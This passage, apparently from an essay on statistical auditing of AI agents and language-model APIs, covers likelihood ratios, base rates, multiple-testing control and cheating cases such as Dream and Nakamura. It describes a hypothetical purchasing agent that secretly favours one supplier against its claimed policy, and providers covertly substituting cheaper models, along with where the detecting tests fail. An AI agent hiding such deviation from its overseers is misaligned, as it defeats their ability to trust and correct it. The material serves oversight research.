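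The informant's correct prediction that an order would carry the number 20461188 produced a likelihood ratio of 90 million. If the auditor allows for a software fault that could put any number at all on one order in 10,000, an honest agent could produce the predicted number with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the ratio falls to about 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000. That is still above 1,000, and the accusation no longer depends on the agent's random-number generator being perfect to eight digits.

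Huber's method lets the errors take any form and differ from one action to the next, but the auditor has to limit their size. If the limit is too large, the test becomes useless. For example, if the auditor allows an error of one percentage point around both 0.01 and 0.03, the two ranges both include 0.02, and no test can tell them apart at that value.

Universal inference, which Larry Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan introduced in 2020, works with almost any set of honest policies. In its running form, the auditor predicts each order from the earlier ones, as in the plug-in method, and multiplies the probabilities these predictions gave to the actual orders. The auditor then divides this product by the highest probability that any policy in the honest set gives to the same log.

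The auditor can safely choose the honest policy after seeing the log, unlike the deviation, because choosing the best-fitting honest policy can only lower the evidence against the agent. If the agent follows some policy in the set, the resulting ratio is never higher than a valid likelihood ratio against that policy, so it reaches 1,000 with probability at most 0.001. This guarantee requires that the auditor can find the best-fitting policy and that the set contains the policy an honest agent follows. A larger set is more likely to contain that policy, but its best member also fits a dishonest agent's log better, so the evidence grows more slowly.

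Computer scientists study a version of the problem in which nobody specifies how the distribution deviates. An identity test uses samples to decide whether they come exactly from a known distribution or from one at least a certain distance away. A tolerant test must also accept every distribution within some smaller distance. The usual distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

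A tolerant test needs a much larger sample than an ordinary identity test when there are many possible outcomes. With k outcomes, the sample needed for an ordinary test grows in proportion to √k, while the sample needed for a tolerant test grows roughly like k / log k if the tolerated distance is a fixed fraction of the forbidden one. For a million outcomes, these figures are 1,000 and about 72,000, ignoring constant factors. This difference doesn't arise with only two outcomes, C and everyone else, but a language model can write far more than a million different answers. The results also assume independent draws from the same distribution, whereas an agent faces a new situation with each order.

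### Audits of language-model services

Most practical experience with inexact claimed policies comes from companies that sell access to language models through an API. A customer pays for a named model, but the provider could save money by secretly answering with a cheaper one. The named model is the claimed policy, and if its weights are public, the auditor can run a copy.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared texts from a service with texts from the published model. Both received the same 25 prompts, fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the paper counted the positions at which two completions of the same prompt had the same token. If the service runs the published model, a completion from the service should match one from the published model at about as many positions as two completions from the same source match each other. The test measures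 the departure from this pattern with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

In simulations with ten completions per prompt and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

The researchers would have been wrong to accuse a provider for using 16-bit precision, because it is common. So when they audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, they treated both versions as honest. They tested each endpoint against each version and flagged it only if both tests rejected. If an endpoint used 16-bit precision, the 16-bit test would reject with probability at most 1 percent, so the probability that both tests rejected was also at most 1 percent.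 This rule loses some statistical power, but it still flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These models are old now, but later audits still use the test.

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that is harder for a dishonest provider to notice, because it sends each prompt to the service only once. It works as follows:

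1. The auditor takes 100 ordinary user prompts and gets one answer to each from the service and 100 from a local copy.
2. The auditor scores each answer by how highly the local model ranked the tokens in it.
3. For each prompt, the auditor finds the position of the service's score among the 100 local scores. If the two models are the same, every position is equally likely.
4. The test rejects if the positions for all the prompts are too far from evenly spread.

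The researchers varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model from none to all, and averaged the power over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three models, the average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than the MMD test's each time. Against 8-bit versions of two of them, it was 0.049, no better than a test that rejects at random 5 percent of the time. Both methods use only the distribution of answers. *DiFR* (2025) notes that other checks use a random seed that the auditor and provider share.

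### Calibrating against many honest deployments

A null hypothesis that allows for 16-bit precision still omits most of the ways in which honest services differ. Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies tried to include more of them. They ran each named model locally in 16 to 19 configurations, varying the temperature, cutoffs, penalties, precision and default prompts. They then set a limit that all the configurations would usually stay within.

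Their audit relies on the fact that changing the temperature or adding a penalty tends to make all the answers more or less surprising, while mixing in a second model adds individual answers that are improbable under the first. The auditor therefore chooses a single temperature that brings the average surprise of 200 answers back to normal, then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations too high.

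If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, an average of about 0.3 answers in every 200 honest ones would exceed that cutoff. But for short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit on answers above the cutoff had to be seven to cover all the honest configurations. This wide null hypothesis makes the audit less sensitive, because a substitute model has to produce more than seven such answers to be detected.

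Mei and colleagues tested the audit on 26 real endpoints that they considered honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. When a substitute answered 10 percent of the 200 requests, the audit detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. Older releases of the same model were harder to detect. When the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the answers were short, the audit detected its predecessor, served by an outside provider, only 33 percent of the time. On long answers, it almost never detected the predecessor served from the developer's own platform, even when that model supplied a quarter of the answers.

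The MMD and rank tests did even worse. With limits that covered the same honest configurations, neither test had any power against 10 percent substitution on short answers. Mei and colleagues adapted the rival methods themselves, so the people who developed those methods might have got better results. Still, the result fits the purchasing example, in which widening the null hypothesis also made a useful test much weaker.

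Leaving a configuration out of the null hypothesis causes the opposite problem. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalty settings, their audit flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of trials. They had found in an earlier study that this endpoint penalizes tokens already present in the text.

Even 6.9 percent would be far too high for public accusations. If an honest provider had a 6.9 percent chance of failing each audit and was audited every week on fresh requests, it would have about a 98 percent chance of failing at least once in a year.

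### What a rejection shows about the provider

Zhu and colleagues found a case where the MMD test rejected a service in every trial, while their own test rejected it in 19 percent. The service had left out the space at the beginning of each answer. When they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21 percent. The MMD test had correctly detected a difference in the texts, but that difference would have been a poor reason to accuse the provider of selling the wrong model.

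Mei and colleagues saw something similar with a provider that openly documents adding its own instructions to prompts. Their audit flagged the provider in 79 percent of trials with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. A rejection shows that a service's answers don't fit any configuration the auditor considered honest, and added instructions can cause this as easily as a substitute model can.

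An auditor needs a different kind of test to identify which model a service runs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. It found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers and audited eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. One method, fingerprinting, compared each endpoint's answers to chosen questions with a database of answers from known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised.

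Chance alone can't explain this. On six endpoints the researchers built, fingerprinting had a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, so 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average. (On the same six, the MMD test had a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent and missed 18.7 percent of substitutions.) But fingerprinting may have identified the wrong model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. Another small open model the researchers tested scored 3 percent on that exam. Fingerprinting picks the closest model in its database, and the model actually served may have been missing from it.

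Passing a fingerprint test proves even less. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the model's fingerprint, but they answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning budget reduced or switched off. Customers would probably care about that change at least as much as about which model they were using.

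None of these tests can establish intent. Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but say this doesn't show what the operator intended. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) identified models from their answers to one-word requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. He compared 34 pairs of providers, where both providers in a pair claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the providers' answers differed more than those of the closest 5 percent of pairs of different models. Bruckner declines to call this fraud, because updated weights, permitted quantization or stored answers could also explain it. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee conclude that ordinary API evidence can support screening but cannot definitively identify the model behind a service.

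A rejection is therefore a reason to suspect the provider and ask which settings it uses. If the provider names a temperature, a penalty or an extra prompt, the auditor can run the copy with those settings and test it against new answers. If the new answers also fail the test, the provider can no longer blame those settings for the mismatch.

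## From strength of evidence to the probability of deviation

Even when the likelihood ratio against the purchasing agent reaches 1,000, the company that owns it will probably still want to know how likely it is that the agent deviates. The company can't work this out from the likelihood ratio alone, because the probability also depends on how common such deviations are.

### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy

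People often confuse the probability of the log if the agent is honest with the probability that the agent is honest, given the log. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, called this the prosecutor's fallacy, after a deputy district attorney who made it in a discussion with one of them. He reasoned that if a suspect shares the perpetrator's blood type, and 10 percent of people have that type, the suspect is guilty with probability 90 percent. By the same logic, if every lawyer owns a briefcase and only one in ten people overall do, a man with a briefcase has a 90 percent chance of being a lawyer. He probably isn't one, because lawyers are so rare.

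This reasoning leaves out the base rate, which here is the share of agents that deviate. If other evidence made the suspect 20 percent likely to be guilty, the blood match would raise that probability to 71 percent, not 90.

The defence attorney's fallacy is to dismiss a match as worthless because many other people would match too. If 1 percent of people have the matching blood type, about 10,000 people in a city of a million have it. The match is still useful evidence, because hardly any of those 10,000 are suspects and the test would have cleared 99 percent of innocent suspects.

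Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a description of a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's mask. Half the students read that an innocent suspect had only a 2 percent chance of matching, and 22 percent of them put the probability of guilt at exactly 98 percent. The others read that 2 percent of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Only 4 percent of this group answered 98 percent, while 17 percent gave the match no weight. Most students avoided both fallacies but underrated the evidence. Their average estimate was 63 percent, when their own initial estimates should have led them to 93 percent.

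In a second experiment, 73 students read an explicit argument for each fallacy. The defence's argument convinced 69 percent of them, the prosecution's argument convinced 29 percent, and only 22 percent rejected both. An auditor who publishes a false-accusation rate should therefore expect some readers to give it too much weight and others too little.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Boonstra and Meester (2024), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, use a form of Bayes' rule that keeps the evidence separate from the base rate:

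posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds of deviation are the probability that the agent deviates divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds take the log into account.

Suppose one purchasing agent in 1,000 secretly favours supplier C, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. One order to C has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 999, or a probability of 0.3 percent. A ratio of 1,000 would raise the prior odds to 1,000 to 999, or about 50 percent, so an auditor who accuses the agent at this threshold is about as likely to be wrong as right.

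Stronger evidence can make the base rate almost irrelevant. Boonstra and Meester analysed an allegation that the bridge players Fantoni and Nunes signalled their cards to each other by laying the first card of a hand horizontally or vertically. The alleged code predicted 83 of 85 cards, which gives a likelihood ratio above 10^19. Boonstra and Meester expect this to convince anyone who didn't start with a probability of exactly zero.

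### A fleet of 10,000 agents

The 50 percent figure is easier to understand as a count. In a fleet of 10,000 purchasing agents with the same base rate, 10 deviate and 9,990 are honest. Suppose the auditor catches all 10 deviating agents with a test whose false-accusation rate is 0.001. The test also accuses about 10 honest agents, so about half of the roughly 20 accusations are false.

Failing the test raises an agent's probability of deviation from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, which is a good reason to investigate. An accuser who says that each accused agent is 99.9 percent likely to have deviated, because only one honest agent in 1,000 fails the test, commits the prosecutor's fallacy. The operator would commit the defence attorney's fallacy by calling the test worthless because ten honest agents also failed it.

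A stricter threshold can reduce the number of false accusations in a large fleet. Testing fewer agents at the same threshold also reduces that number, but it doesn't make any given accusation more reliable. If the auditor had tested a single agent chosen at random from this fleet, an accusation against it would still have been false about half the time.

### Sally Clark and the 1 in 73 million figure

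In November 1999, a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of smothering her two infant children. Watkins reports in *Conviction by mathematical error?* that the majority was 10 to 2. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified as an expert witness about the alternative explanation, that both children died of sudden infant death syndrome (cot death). He took a published estimate of the chance of one cot death in a family like Clark's, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two.

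Squaring the figure is correct only if the two deaths are independent. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second cot death in the same family much more likely. The online mathematics magazine Plus put the chance of a second death after a first at roughly 1 in 100. Starting from a rate of 1 in 1,303 for a first cot death, it estimated the chance of two at about 1 in 130,000.

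An auditor can make the same mistake with a log. Suppose the purchasing agent's software splits some large orders in two and reuses the chosen supplier for the second half. Two orders to C may then come from a single random draw. An auditor who treats two such orders as independent multiplies the evidence by 9 instead of 3.

Some newspapers presented Meadow's figure as the probability that Clark was innocent, which it would not have been even if it were correct. The society pointed out that two murders in one family are also very unlikely, so the jury needed to compare the two explanations. For example, if the chance of two murders in such a family had been 1 in 730 million, two cot deaths would have been ten times as likely, even using Meadow's figure.

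The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2000 but quashed it in 2003, after it emerged that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed medical test results.

### Hikaru Nakamura's winning streak

In November 2023, the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players of fast chess, might have cheated online. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 three-minute games on Chess.com, and Kramnik thought this too improbable. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), Chess.com generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

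Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, replied that Kramnik had committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Nakamura was rated on average 366 points above his opponents, which they took to mean that he would win any one game with probability 0.89. The chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games was then 0.0286. They assumed that a cheater would certainly get this result, so the likelihood ratio in favour of cheating was about 35. With a base rate of cheating of 1 in 10,000, the probability that Nakamura was innocent was 99.65 percent.

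This base rate has little support. It comes from a newspaper headline quoting another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, who said that online "it must be 1 in 10,000" but that there are millions of games. He may have meant games rather than players. In an interview in The Hindu, he said of online cheating, "I don't know the percentage".

The probability of innocence depends on the assumed base rate of cheating. Maharaj and colleagues also tried a base rate of 1 in 500, which lowered the probability to 93.5 percent. According to TarjeiJS in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, Chess.com estimated that fewer than 2 percent of players cheat in most of its weekly events for titled players. With a base rate of 2 percent, the same calculation gives a 58 percent probability of innocence. But an average for all titled players may be much too high for Nakamura. *A Chess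 Scandal Revisited II* argues that he had little reason to cheat, because he already beats almost everyone and would put his career at risk.

The likelihood ratio is also uncertain. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, used the ratings in each game, allowed for draws, and put the probability of the streak at 1 in 521. If we combine this with the 2 percent base rate and again assume that a cheater would certainly produce the streak, the probability that Nakamura cheated is 91 percent.

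That result is misleading because Kramnik singled out the streak for looking suspicious. Nakamura had played 57,421 games on the site by July 2024. Rosenthal simulated this whole record 10,000 times, using only the players' ratings. The least probable streak in the real record had a probability of 1 in 6,943, and 45 percent of the simulations contained one at least as improbable. He found the streaks unsurprising, and still did after restricting the analysis to three-minute games and leaving Nakamura's games out of the model, as Kramnik had demanded.

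Nakamura himself had complained of cherry-picking. Maharaj and colleagues rejected this complaint by appealing to the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence depends only on the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. *A Chess Scandal Revisited* responds that the principle allows analysts to ignore results that could have occurred but didn't, but not games that Nakamura played. The analysis should have covered his other games too, or tested the suspicion on new ones.

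Rosenthal warns that ordinary-looking streaks don't prove honesty either. Someone who cheats in every game would earn a high rating, which would make long streaks look normal. Similarly, an auditor who estimates the purchasing agent's claimed policy from its past orders can't detect favouritism that was there from the start.

### Base rates for AI agents

An auditor of AI agents could start with the results of earlier audits. Gao et al. and Zhang et al. each flagged more than a third of the language-model endpoints they audited. But neither share is a base rate for how often purchasing agents favour a supplier, and some of the flags may be false.

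If the test's error rates are known, the auditor can correct for this:

base rate = (share flagged − alpha) / (1 − beta − alpha)

Suppose a test with an alpha of 0.001 and a beta of 0.05 flags 20 of 10,000 agents. The formula gives a base rate of about 1 in 950, but chance variation in the number of flags makes any rate from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 plausible. If a small error in the auditor's copy has raised the real alpha to 0.002, the estimate falls to zero.

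A more reliable way to estimate the base rate of deviation is to choose agents at random and investigate them thoroughly, including their operators' contracts and payments. When deviations are rare, this requires investigating many agents. If investigators found nothing wrong with 3,000 agents, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the base rate was below about 1 in 1,000.

The base rate also has to match the stated deviation. Boonstra and Meester note that a pair of bridge players could cheat with many different codes, so they are less likely to be using one particular code than to be cheating at all. If one agent in 1,000 secretly favours some supplier, and there are 100 equally likely suppliers, one in 100,000 favours C. A rebate agreement with C would justify a much higher figure. Agents that share an operator and instructions may all favour C or all be honest, so a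 large fleet may provide little more information about the base rate than one agent.

When nobody knows the base rate, the same evidence can support very different conclusions:

| Base rate | Probability of deviation at a ratio of 1,000 | At a ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 99.999% |

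More orders can settle much of this disagreement. If the agent really uses C with probability 0.03, about 175 more orders will, on average, offset a base rate ten times lower.

### Bugs, silent updates and compromised inputs

More orders can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same log. A software bug could make the purchasing agent use C for 3 percent of orders without anyone intending it. So could a silent update, in which the vendor replaces the underlying model without telling the operator. In both cases the actual policy differs from the claimed one, so the agent has deviated, but the operator may not have known. Thompson and Schumann's calculations have a similar limit, because they assume the only issue is who committed the crime and not, for example, the person's state of mind.

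Suppose that out of every 1,000 agents, one deliberately favours C, five have a bug with the same effect, and 994 work as claimed. At a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probabilities are about 14 percent for favouritism, 71 percent for a bug and 14 percent for an agent that works as claimed. With more orders, the probability that the agent works as claimed shrinks towards zero, but the probability of favouritism never rises above one in six, because a bug remains five times as likely.

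To tell a software fault from deliberate favouritism, the auditor needs evidence that would look different under each explanation. A bug in shared software should also affect agents run by other companies. If an update caused the deviation, the agent's choices should have changed on the day it was installed. Deliberate favouritism might stop when a rebate agreement ends.

A compromised input can make an agent appear to have deviated from its claimed policy when it has followed it. Suppose the agent claims to use C more often when C quotes the lowest price, and an attacker alters the price feed so that C looks cheapest more often than it is. The extra orders to C are no evidence of deviation if the log contains the prices the agent saw, but if it contains the real prices, the agent appears to favour C more than it claims to.

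### What error guarantees leave unanswered

Frequentist statisticians judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong in repeated use, and don't assign a probability to a claim such as "this agent deviates". They can reply that an accuser doesn't need a base rate. With a false-accusation rate of 0.001, every honest agent has the same 0.001 chance of being wrongly accused, whether deviations are common or rare. Operators can agree to that rate in advance without agreeing on how many of them cheat.

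*Chess Signatures of Play* proposes a monitor of this kind for chess that limits a player's lifetime risk of being falsely accused. In 400 simulated runs of 46 games each, the monitor never flagged an honest player modelled on Nakamura.

The error rate also helps predict how many false accusations a threshold will produce, which the posterior probability alone does not show. *The Doomsday Argument in Chess* (2020) considers a test score that an honest player has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching, and assumes that every cheat reaches it. In face-to-face tournaments, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10 in 11 players with this score are cheats. Online, with a base rate of 1 percent, the figure is 99.9 percent. But people play so many more games online that the same threshold would punish more honest players each year, even though each accusation is more likely to be correct.

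The guarantee still doesn't tell the company how likely an accused agent is to be honest. If no agent in the fleet of 10,000 deviates, a test with a false-accusation rate of 0.001 accuses about ten agents, all wrongly, without violating the guarantee. Boonstra and Meester object to frequentist tests for this reason, since a court wants to know which hypothesis is more likely given the data. They think an expert witness should report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. An auditor could likewise publish the ratio and let the company and the operator apply their own base rates, but those two would still have to agree on how probable a deviation must be before anyone acts on it.

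## Testing many agents at once

A threshold of 1,000 led to about ten false accusations in a fleet of 10,000 agents, and running several tests on each agent adds more. If the auditor also tests every purchasing agent separately for favouring each of 100 suppliers, the chance of accusing an honest agent rises to as much as 10 percent, or up to about 1,000 agents across the fleet. Looking back over a year for the most suspicious run of consecutive weeks also raises the risk, because the auditor is choosing from 1,378 possible runs.

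The auditor can account for multiple suppliers and weeks within each agent's own evidence by dividing the initial dollar among them before any betting starts. Each agent then has a single e-value, however many suspicions it covers, and the auditor only has to account for the number of agents.

### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false accusation among all agents tested. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accusations that are false, counted as zero if the auditor accuses nobody. Suppose the auditor accuses 20 agents and one of them is honest. The audit fails the family-wise standard, just as it would if all 20 were honest, but only 5 percent of the accusations are false, which may be tolerable under the false discovery standard. If every agent tested is honest, the two rates are equal, because any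 accusation makes the false share 100 percent.

Bonferroni's method controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the allowed rate equally among the agents. With a limit of 5 percent and 10,000 agents, each honest agent may have at most a 5 in a million chance of being accused, so the auditor needs a likelihood ratio of 10,000 / 0.05, or 200,000. The method works whether or not the agents' logs are independent, because the chance of accusing at least one honest agent is never more than the sum of the chances of accusing each one.

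### Benjamini-Hochberg and e-BH

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, review their procedure, which works as follows for this fleet:

1. The auditor calculates a p-value for each agent and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. The auditor compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05 / 10,000.
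3. The auditor finds the largest k for which the p-value is within this limit, and accuses the k agents with the smallest p-values.

If ten agents end up on the list, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00005, which is ten times Bonferroni's limit. But the guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent (roughly, a small p-value for one honest agent must not make large ones more likely for the others). Without such an assumption, the false discovery rate for K agents can be up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K times its target. For 10,000 agents this factor is about 9.8, so a 5 percent target guarantees only that the rate is at most 49 percent. The auditor can restore the 5 percent guarantee by dividing the target by 9.8, a correction due to Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli.

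Wang and Ramdas designed a version for e-values, called e-BH, that needs no such correction. The auditor sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K / (alpha × k), and accuses the top k agents. Suppose the six highest ratios in the fleet are those below and all the others are under 10:

| Rank | Agent's likelihood ratio | Ratio needed at this rank |
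|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 66,667 |
| 4 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 41,000 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 9,000 | 33,333 |

The agent at rank 5 is the furthest down the list to meet its limit, so the auditor accuses the top five, including the agents at ranks 1 and 4, which missed their own limits. Bonferroni's method would accuse none of them.

If the auditor accuses R agents, each has an e-value E of at least K / (alpha × R), so 1/R is at most alpha × E / K. Each accused honest agent adds 1/R to the false share, and therefore adds at most alpha × E / K. There are at most K honest agents, and each one's e-value averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most alpha. The e-values don't need to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related.

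According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the same argument covers any list of S agents whose e-values are all at least K / (alpha × S). An auditor can therefore leave some agents off the list for other reasons, as long as the rest meet the higher threshold for a shorter list. Wang and Ramdas concede that p-values often detect more when their assumptions hold.

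### Ten deviating agents among 10,000

Suppose the fleet's ten deviating agents use supplier C with probability 0.03. If a deviating agent's ratio grows at the average rate, it reaches the 200,000 that Bonferroni requires after about 930 orders. If e-BH lists all ten, each needs a ratio of only 20,000, which takes about 750 orders.

Real logs scatter widely around this average path. After 750 orders, only about half of the ten have a ratio above 20,000. A shorter list requires a higher ratio, so e-BH would usually lead to four or five accusations. Bonferroni's method would already have led to about four, because it counts any agent whose ratio has ever reached 200,000, whereas e-BH uses all the ratios at the same moment. For this fleet, e-BH therefore has a much smaller advantage than the gap of 180 orders suggests. The advantage grows when deviation is common. With 1,000 deviating agents,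 the required ratio could fall to 200, which takes about 400 orders to reach.

Gauthier and colleagues compared the two approaches over 300 runs of a two-player game with two actions per player. This gave four possible deviations to test, two of them real but weak. With four deviations and an allowed error rate of 20 percent, the family-wise procedure needed one running e-value to reach 20, while e-BH could also raise an alarm when two reached 10. e-BH never raised its alarm later than the family-wise procedure. This was guaranteed because an e-value of 20 is enough for e-BH too, so the experiment measures only how much earlier its alarm comes. The advantage was larger in games with more players and actions.

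When an e-BH procedure stops every running e-value at the first alarm, its guarantee on the false discovery rate covers the list of accused agents at that moment. An auditor who publishes a new list every week and never withdraws a name can't rely on that guarantee for the combined list.

### Copies of one model

Ten thousand purchasing agents may all run on the same language model, read the same price feed and receive the same software update on the same day, which makes their logs far from independent. In an extreme case, 10,000 honest agents share one random seed and receive identical orders, so their logs are identical. Under e-BH, the auditor accuses the entire fleet once the agents' common ratio reaches 20, the threshold for accusing all 10,000. This happens with probability at most 5 percent, so the guarantee holds. But an operator who hears that "5 percent of accusations are false"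 probably doesn't imagine a small chance of 10,000 false accusations at once.

A shared error in the auditor's reference copy is worse, because it makes an honest agent's e-value average more than 1, and the proof of e-BH requires an average of at most 1. But Wang and Ramdas show that if honest e-values average up to 1.1, the limit on the false discovery rate rises only from 5 to 5.5 percent. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the original limit holds as long as the honest agents' expected e-values add up to no more than the number of agents tested, so errors in different directions can cancel.

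When the agents are copies of one model, their errors are all in the same direction. If honest agents really use C with probability 0.015, for example, an honest agent's e-value averages about 1,900 after 750 orders, so the limit on the false discovery rate is useless. In this fleet, e-BH would then list roughly 50 honest agents and six deviating ones, even if every agent draws its suppliers independently. Each honest agent added to the list also lowers the ratio needed to add the next.

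If most of the 10,000 agents use C about 1.5 percent of the time, either the reference is wrong or the whole fleet deviates, and the auditor should find out which before accusing any agent. Allowing for a range of honest probabilities, such as anything up to 0.02, is safer than replacing the reference probability of 0.01 with the fleet's average. An auditor who used the average would find only agents that differ from the others, and would clear a fleet whose shared software favours C.

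### Agents that keep arriving

Bonferroni and e-BH both need the number of agents in advance. If companies keep deploying new ones, the auditor can use e-LOND, a method from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023). Before the first agent arrives, the auditor fixes a sequence of positive weights that add up to at most 1. The permitted error for agent number t is then:

alpha for agent t = overall alpha × weight t × (accusations so far + 1)

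The auditor accuses the agent if its e-value is at least 1 divided by this number. The false discovery rate stays within its limit at every point in the sequence, however the e-values depend on each other. Other online methods use p-values and need further conditions. For example, *e-GAI* (2025) describes SupLORD, which requires each honest agent's p-value to remain valid given what came before.

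When agents are tested in an open-ended sequence, later accusations require stronger evidence. With weights of 1 / (t × (t + 1)) and an overall alpha of 5 percent, accusing the thousandth agent requires a ratio of about 20 million if no earlier agent has been accused, and about 2 million if nine have. A deviating agent takes about 1,280 orders to reach the higher figure and 1,100 to reach the lower one.

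The false discovery rate is also only an average, so the share of false accusations in a particular list can be much higher than 5 percent. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) studies procedures with a stronger guarantee for the same setting. The auditor can choose any group of agents, even after seeing the results, and the procedure gives a minimum number of them that deviate. With probability at least 95 percent, all these minimums are correct at once. An auditor could report, for example, that at least eight of the ten accused agents deviate, without saying which eight.

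### The Minecraft speedrunner Dream

A dispute over a computer game shows how much an accusation can depend on the number of tests counted. In October 2020, the YouTuber Dream submitted a very fast completion of Minecraft to the public rankings. To finish the game, players need ender pearls and blaze rods, which it gives out by chance. Volunteer moderators examined six of his livestreams and published a report in December. Dream had received pearls in 42 of 262 trades, although the game's code sets the probability at 20/423, which would give about 12 on average. He had received rods from 211 of 305 defeated monsters, although the code sets that probability at one half.

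The chance of at least 42 pearls is about 1 in 177 billion, but the moderators didn't rely on this figure, because someone had picked out these streams for looking lucky. For the pearls they made three corrections:

- For stopping, they imagined a dishonest investigator who recalculates the p-value after every trade and stops when it looks worst for Dream. This roughly doubled the probability.
- For the choice of streams, they noted that Dream's 11 streams contain 66 runs of consecutive streams, and allowed for the most suspicious of these. The probability rose to about 1 in 1.2 billion.
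- For the choice of player, they allowed for 1,000 players whom someone might have investigated in the same way. This gave about 1 in 1.2 million.

The moderators looked at the rods because of the pearls, so the rods needed only the correction for stopping. They combined the two results and multiplied by 90 to allow for other pairs of chance events they might have examined. This gave an upper limit of 1 in 7.5 trillion on the chance that any player in the community would ever be this lucky.

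Dream hired an anonymous astrophysicist through the consulting site Photoexcitation, and the astrophysicist put the chance at 1 in 10 million. The main disagreements were over how many streams to count and how to model a player who stops trading once he has enough pearls. Smith reports in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team* that the moderators rejected this analysis. In January 2021 the astrophysicist accepted some of their objections, including one about the number of streamers, and revised the estimate to 1 in 100 million. Photoexcitation's *Agreements with and Counterarguments to “Response of Critique of Dream Investigation Results”* (2021) calls even this figure very strong evidence that Dream cheated.

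The two final estimates differ by a factor of 75,000, yet both sides thought the evidence was strong. A case that depended on whether to count 1,000 players or 10,000 would be weak. Testing the rods alone would also avoid most of this argument if only the pearls had drawn attention to these streams. The rods would then be close to a fresh test, and their corrected p-value, multiplied by nine for the other possible events, is still about 1 in 2.4 billion. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who said he hadn't examined the case, suggested in a discussion of *Dream Investigation Results Official Report by the Minecraft Speedrunning Team* (2020) that Dream could settle the question with another run under controlled conditions.

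The moderators removed the record. In May 2021, Vice's *Huge ‘Minecraft’ Streamer ‘Dream’ Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal* reported that Dream had admitted using "a disallowed modification during ~6 of my live streams". He said he hadn't known it was active, according to PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run*. The moderators had therefore correctly inferred from the statistics that the game's probabilities had changed, but the statistics couldn't show whether he had changed them on purpose. The moderators could also read the exact probabilities in the game's code, an advantage that auditors of AI agents usually lack.

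### The individual accused

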